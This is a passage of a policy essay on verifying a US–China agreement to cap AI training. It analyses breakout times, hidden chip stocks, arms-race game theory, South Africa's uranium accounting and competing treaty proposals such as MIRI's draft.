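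In this game, each state is unsure how much its rival wants to arm, which depends partly on the rival's capability. Baliga and Sjöström point out that nuclear weapons would be much cheaper for a country with access to Soviet expertise and material. Hidden chips and a secret training method would likewise make a breakout easier for a state, so doubts about its breakout time could start the same spiral. But the game has no inspectors, and neither state can wait to see what the other does. If an agreement leaves time to respond to most plausible breakouts, states have much less reason to act on a small fear.

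### What talking can do

Baliga and Sjöström then let the two states exchange messages before they choose. They found an equilibrium in which some states admit to being tough, even though every state wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful.

States with very low costs of building and states with high costs both call themselves doves, while those in between call themselves hawks. If both states are hawks, neither builds, because each knows that the other is not a committed builder. If one is a hawk and the other a dove, both build. If both are doves, high-cost states hold back, but very low-cost states build and take advantage of them. The states in between are willing to call themselves hawks because they care most about matching their rival's choice, and doing so guarantees that they will. Once these states have identified themselves, few of the remaining doves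 are only slightly reluctant to build, so fear can no longer spread from one state to the next.

As committed builders become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero, but they have to be very rare before both states are likely to hold back. With the numbers above, where 5 percent of states are committed to building, the chance that both hold back is only 44 percent in equilibrium. If *µ* is 0.04, only 0.5 percent of states are committed and the chance rises to 73 percent. In most of the remaining cases, one state arms against a rival that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström prove that talk cannot prevent any arms races without allowing some exploitation of this kind. Their example is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

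### Doubts that deter cheating

A state considering cheating is uncertain too. B does not know how many chips and staff A has in reserve, or whether one of B's own engineers is talking to A's intelligence service. B can infer little from A's silence, because agencies often hide what they know to protect their sources. B also cannot test its chance of being caught, because the first attempt at cheating is already a violation.

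Suppose B needs eight months to break out and knows that A needs either six or twelve to detect and respond. B would gain 6 if it succeeded and lose 10 if it failed, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 62.5 percent. If B thinks the two response times are equally likely, it complies. If A published its true response time, B would comply if it were six months and cheat if it were twelve, so secrecy protects A when its response is slow.

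The effect reverses if B is more confident that A is slow. If B puts the chance at 70 percent, it will cheat whether or not A is slow, and an A that could respond in six months would have done better to prove it. Ambiguity deters a rival only if a typical response would be fast enough to deter it. A also cannot count on a secret reserve to deter B unless B suspects it exists, and a suspected reserve may look like preparation for a breakout.

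The instability argument assumes that each state plans for the worst when judging the threat from its rival, but not when judging its own chances of cheating successfully. If B planned for the worst in both cases, it would assume that A would catch it almost at once, and it would not cheat in secret. B might still leave the agreement openly. But an open race is risky when B does not know how fast A is, and a cautious B would have to assume that A is very fast.

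### What a race is like when rivals know more

Researchers have used some models of AI races to study how information affects the danger once states are racing. These models do not include the option of staying in an agreement, but they help estimate the risks of leaving one.

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how much safety the winner gave up. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team if a rival succeeds. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. For two teams,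 their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability ranges from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability ranges from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, disaster is least likely when teams know no one's capability, because a team that does not know whether it is ahead has less reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capability or only their own depends on the race. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When everyone's capability is known, the leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information can be dangerous, but their model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins.

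Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, removed that assumption. In their model luck matters too, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a small lead wins. If two states' scores differ by *k* and decisiveness is *m*, the leader wins with probability

*e*<sup>*mk*</sup> ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>*mk*</sup>)

In the main example, with high enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge of capability is riskier than private knowledge only if *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. In less decisive races, knowing each other's capability makes rivals safer, because a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners would not help it much. If the loser's project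 can also cause a disaster, both states take more risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four Cold War cases: Soviet boasting about missiles, Sputnik, South Africa's secret bomb and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The boasting led the United States to think it was far behind and to build quickly, whereas credible disclosure might have calmed it. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed that the Soviet satellite programme was only slightly ahead of the American one, and the United States sped up. The cases fit the model, but four selected examples are a weak test of it. There is also some experimental evidence against the finding that laggards may give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development, although this result came from an exploratory analysis of a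 short, simplified game.

Inspections under an AI agreement would teach each state more about the other's capability. If the agreement then collapsed while the two were close in capability and small leads were decisive, the race would probably be more dangerous than one between states that knew less about each other. The risk of such a race gives both states more reason to stay in the agreement, but it could still collapse.

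Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that are racing and would each stop if the other did. Stopping is permanent, and each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, neither may ever stop, because the first to do so would fall behind before its rival noticed. They also add a chance that the rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may race on or stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection can make an immediate stop harder to reach, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe only when detection is faster still, since the rival then sees the stop and follows almost immediately.

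## Narrowing the uncertainty, and agreements that tolerate it

A government that plans on the shortest plausible breakout time gains little from evidence that only improves its median estimate. In the worked example, state A thinks state B has hidden between 20,000 and 500,000 chips, and A's 5th percentile for B's breakout time is 41 days without setup. If A's spies then prove that B has at least 50,000, A's estimate of the chance of a breakout within 90 days rises from 16 to 21 percent, because the cases ruled out are mostly slow breakouts. To reassure A, inspectors have to rule out very large stocks or very efficient secret methods.

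Narrowing the range for chips from a factor of five either way to a factor of two would raise A's 5th percentile from 41 days to 79. Narrowing the range for methods from a factor of three to 1.5 would raise it only to 55. Even a perfect count of B's chips would raise it only to 96 days, because A would still be unsure about B's methods.

### Following chips from the factory

Chip accounting is easiest at the factory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors would record each new AI chip at the factory and track it until it was installed in a declared data centre. The United States and China could also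 limit yearly production, so that neither accumulated enough chips for a rapid breakout. That would slow the loss of warning time that Gan's model predicts during a pause.

Factory monitoring stops a hidden stock from growing but does not find the chips already in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking these chips through their sales and resales, not just searching for suspicious buildings. A state could divide a cluster among ordinary data centres, and about 500 sites worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in two years a new cluster would need only about 55 megawatts to match the computing power of one that draws 140 today.

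The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires states to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to declare them, though the plan for finding undeclared clusters allows two years for the smallest. The table shows how quickly a hidden cluster could exceed the cap, using the draft's fairly optimistic assumption about chip speed. The third column does the same for the 10<sup>27</sup>-operation run in the worked example.

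| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach the cap | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | Year 2 |

MIRI rates satellites and electricity data as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. For the smallest clusters, it relies mainly on sales records, whistleblowers and monitoring of the black market. If the dangerous run takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations, missing one cluster of 100 chips hardly changes the shortest plausible breakout time, but missing a thousand of them could change it a great deal if B knew how to train one model across them all. The draft therefore bans research on training across scattered sites.

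Accounting for nearly all of a rival's chips may not be enough. ChinaTalk's median estimate of China's computing power was the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. A count accurate to within 5 percent could still miss 140,000 of them, more than B has in the worked example.

### South Africa's missing uranium

A baseline declaration lists what a state holds when an agreement begins. Inspectors can check that the list is correct by counting what is on it, but checking that it is complete is harder because they have to look for things that may have been left off. In an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, a former IAEA inspector recalled that the agency decided after its experience in Iraq and North Korea that correctness was "not good enough". South Africa was the next large test of the agency's ability to check completeness.

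South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then secretly dismantled them and melted down the uranium before signing its inspection agreement in September 1991. It declared the uranium but not the bombs. Inspectors had to work out whether its pilot enrichment plant had produced any highly enriched uranium beyond what South Africa declared. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how they compared the U-235 that had entered the plant with the U-235 in its products and waste, and checked the result against operating records and electricity use. South Africa had to keep records for only five years, but many survived from the mid-1970s.

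The two sides of the account did not match. The likeliest reason was that the plant's managers had never measured the waste carefully, because it was worth so little. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, showed how much this mattered. The plant had left about 370,643 kilograms of waste, with an average U-235 content of 0.456 percent and a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Two standard errors therefore came to

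2 × 370,643 × 0.00071 = 526 kilograms of U-235

That was enough for nearly ten bombs of South Africa's type. From an official's remarks, Cochran inferred that the discrepancy itself was between 88 and 105 kilograms, or about two bombs' worth. The discrepancy was well within the margin of error, so no one could tell from the accounts whether South Africa had hidden any uranium.

Inspectors reduced the doubt by examining thousands of records of the plant's history, including reports on chemical losses peculiar to the South African process. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (September 1993) reported that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made. According to Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015), the two sides then spent years measuring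 small quantities of uranium in thousands of waste drums, which slightly increased the declared stock.

South Africa is encouraging evidence that inspectors can reconstruct past production if a government opens its records and lets them go where they ask. But in September 1992, six months before President de Klerk revealed the bomb programme, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Before that announcement, inspectors had visited the desert site where South Africa had drilled two test shafts, and a disused building that Cochran thinks was probably used for early weapons work. They were right about the uranium but had not discovered that South Africa knew how to turn it into bombs, and that knowledge would have shortened a new breakout.

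An AI baseline would have similar strengths and weaknesses. Inspectors could use sales and electricity records to put an upper limit on how many chips a state might have hidden and how much training it might already have done. But they cannot account for methods or models in the same way, because a state can copy them without using anything up.

### Looking for what nobody declared

The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret plants. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on enrichment and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. The IAEA can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in these states is in peaceful use, while for most other states it concludes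 this only about the material they have declared.

The protocol lengthens the shortest plausible breakout time by making it harder to build and supply a secret plant, though it does not slow down centrifuges. A state can also refuse the protocol or stop applying it. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and each time it stopped, outsiders had less reason to rule out a hidden plant.

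A similar protocol for AI could cover chip purchases, data-centre construction and power connections. It would work less well for detecting training runs, because enriched uranium can leave particles that are detectable for years, while a deleted training run may leave no trace at the site.

The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 a year in each country. If a hidden cluster could be in any of 500 data centres, 20 random visits would have a 4 percent chance of finding it. If intelligence agencies cut the list to 40, the chance would be 50 percent. Inspections therefore do most to raise the low end of A's breakout estimate when A already has good information about where to look.

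The draft also forbids states to interfere with one another's satellites and other intelligence gathering, or to hide their activities from such monitoring. Building a concealed data centre would therefore be a violation before any training began, which could add months of warning. States might still try to hide data centres in unusual places, such as underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether underwater centres could work at the scale needed to train leading models.

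### People who know the methods

Secret methods are most likely to be discovered through the people who use them. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. A rival might likewise notice that leading AI researchers had changed jobs or disappeared from public view. The MIRI draft proposes interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in some organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, who estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

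The draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Suppose each member of a covert project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 87 percent with 200 members and 18 percent with 20. Whistleblowing is therefore more likely to expose a large hidden cluster, which needs builders and technicians, than a few researchers with a better training method. In either case, a government would make reports less likely by choosing loyal people and watching them.

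Inspectors could learn something about methods by testing the models that states train legally. Under the draft, they would also check that larger permitted runs used only approved techniques. These measures would reveal progress that had reached ordinary use, but a state planning a breakout would keep its best method out of any run that inspectors would examine.

### When inspections make a state less safe

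A state that is complying with an agreement may still refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections have to reveal enough to show compliance but not so much that a rival could exploit the information in a conflict, and that often no level of inspection does both.

Suppose inspectors need a 60 percent chance of catching B to deter it from cheating. A gains 15 units more from keeping the agreement than from starting a conflict, but inspections expose B's secrets, and each ten percentage points of detection makes a conflict worth three units more to A. Above 50 percent, A would do better to start a conflict. B cannot safely allow inspections above that level, and A cannot accept a level below 60 percent because it would not deter B. If inspections at 60 percent exposed half as many secrets, both would accept them.

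Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections gave A no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. B could arm just as quickly without a deal, so a perfectly monitored deal would leave A no worse off militarily, and both would avoid the costs of an arms race. A short breakout time therefore cannot by itself explain why an agreement fails.

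Coe and Vaynman find evidence for their argument in very different periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 partly because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check them from outside. The arms races in the study account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem they describe might not have caused all of that spending, since Britain and Iraq had other motives too.

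The difficulty of inspecting an AI site depends on what inspectors need to know. Counting chips reveals little about the models running on them, but a complete register of their locations would help an attacker. The MIRI draft calls for states to gather their chips in fewer places, partly so that others can disable them after a violation. This could deter a breakout, but it gives the monitoring state the kind of advantage that Coe and Vaynman think makes the other side refuse. Checking what the chips are computing could expose commercial models, customers' data and military work. Checking for secret methods is riskier still, because an inspector who understood a new method could take it back to their own country.

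The theory also assumes that a state can make its arming visible by granting enough access. That is plausible for chips, but no amount of access would prove that none of B's engineers had a better method stored on a laptop.

Some checks can show that a state is complying without revealing much else. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside a missile factory could weigh and scan vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not enter the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes similar checks for data centres. Devices that both sides have examined could record the data passing between chips or measure the chips' electricity use. A secure computer could then rerun parts of the declared work and report only whether the results matched.

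If 5 percent of a data centre's computation is not what its operator declared, and every false declaration produces a mismatch when rerun, inspectors who rerun 60 randomly chosen pieces have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They can do this without seeing the model or its code. This is a strong reply to Coe and Vaynman for declared data centres, although Baker and colleagues warn that a state could probably get round the chip-based checks until engineers solve several hard problems. The method doesn't help with undeclared data centres, which inspectors would have to find first.

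Political uncertainty may sometimes make agreement easier. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between adversaries possible.

### Terms that work despite doubt

If inspectors cannot lengthen A's worst-case estimate enough, negotiators can change the agreement so that less depends on it. The simplest way is to set the training cap well below the level they fear. The MIRI draft sets it below the compute DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, to leave room for better methods. If efficiency triples each year, every tenfold cut in the cap adds about two years before a permitted run can reach a given capability. But a lower cap also denies companies useful models that might never have been dangerous.

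A slower permitted restart is less clearly helpful. Suppose both states disconnect the fast links between their chips, which adds three months to the time each needs to resume advanced training. If B breaks out openly and A responds by resuming training too, both take three months longer and A's warning margin stays the same. If B cheats with hidden chips, only A is slower, and its margin shrinks by three months. The measure could still prevent the spiral in which each state fears the other's ready reserve. But to improve its margin, A needs a different response or a way to restart sooner than B.

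The MIRI draft mentions one such response, in which each country can permanently shut off the other's declared clusters. A could then stop an open breakout at once. But either government could also cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated quarrel, and B would not put a switch in its hidden chips.

The two states could avoid drawing opposite conclusions from the same chip count by agreeing on values for chip speed, utilisation, setup time and yearly efficiency gains, and revising them on a set date. The IAEA's standard amount of highly enriched uranium for a bomb, 25 kilograms of U-235, is a similar fixed value. By Albright's figures, South Africa's bombs contained about 55 kilograms of highly enriched uranium each, while Cochran thought a more advanced design might need only 12.5 kilograms of U-235. Inspectors can plan around the standard even though it matches neither design. An agreed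 formula for AI would also stop officials from stacking one cautious value on another, but it could not stop a government from secretly believing that its rival had better methods than those assumed in the formula.

An AI agreement could require consultation before any state gives notice to withdraw, so that a state under suspicion has a chance to answer. The MIRI draft requires the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. If A fears a breakout in two months, a five-day wait matters little, and B may be able to settle the question with a purchase record or a site visit.

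Graded responses go further by matching A's action to how sure it is that B has violated the agreement. A response is worthwhile when the chance of a violation exceeds the ratio of the harm the response does to the harm it would prevent if the violation were real. Suppose extra inspections would do 1 unit of harm to A and prevent 50, sanctions would do 10 and prevent 40, and restarting its own training would do 30 and prevent 60. A should then ask for inspections when the chance of a violation is above 2 percent, impose sanctions only above 25 percent, and restart training only above 50 percent. A worst-case planner who treats every suspicion as certain would skip the inspections that might have shown B to be innocent.

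The MIRI draft lists responses that range from extra monitoring to sanctions, sabotage and military strikes, but its rules would make it procedurally easier for the United States and China to attack a suspected site than to inspect it. A challenge inspection needs the consent of both countries, so either could block an inspection of itself. But a country with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "Protective Actions", including strikes on data centres, and the council reviews the action afterwards. The draft calls such actions a last resort.

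If B refused an inspection, that would be some evidence that it had a hidden cluster. If A initially thought there was a 10 percent chance of one, and B would refuse 80 percent of the time if it had one and 20 percent of the time if it didn't, a refusal should raise A's estimate to 31 percent. That might justify sanctions, but it is well short of what A would need to restart training, let alone attack.

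### What current proposals assume about hidden capacity

Every detailed proposal accepts that inspectors will miss something. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and colleagues, treats verifiability as a matter of degree. The other main proposals differ in how much hidden capacity they allow for and how they would handle it.

| Proposal | Hidden or unmonitored capacity | Main way of coping with it |
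|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Separate clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, and larger ones until inspectors find them | A low training cap, a ban on some research and a two-year search |
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Projects too small to use thousands of chips for several months | Six largely independent kinds of check on larger projects |
| Plan A, 2026 | About 1.5 percent of the world's AI chips | Legal AI keeps advancing, so a covert project struggles to overtake it |
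| Finke, 2026 | A state outside the agreement with enough chips for a run at the limit | Four months' notice before any member leaves |

These proposals are not fully compatible. A cluster of 1,000 chips could break MIRI's cap in 12 days but is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. A stock as large as the one Plan A tolerates, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do so in 11 minutes.

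The MIRI draft, unlike Plan A, would halt progress in legally permitted AI, so even a slow covert project would eventually pull ahead. Its enforcers would therefore have to find more of the chips and stop more of the research than Plan A's would. The research ban could leave a covert project with fewer new methods to copy, but it is also the rule inspectors would find hardest to check.

Both plans leave millions of declared chips in place, so an open breakout could be fast under either. The MIRI draft considers a stricter alternative, in which states dismantle their AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI rejects this because the world would lose the use of existing AI, and because MIRI thinks inspectors could monitor the chips instead. A government that insisted on a long breakout time even in the worst case might prefer the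 stricter version, but it would still have to consider any chips its rival had hidden before the dismantling began.
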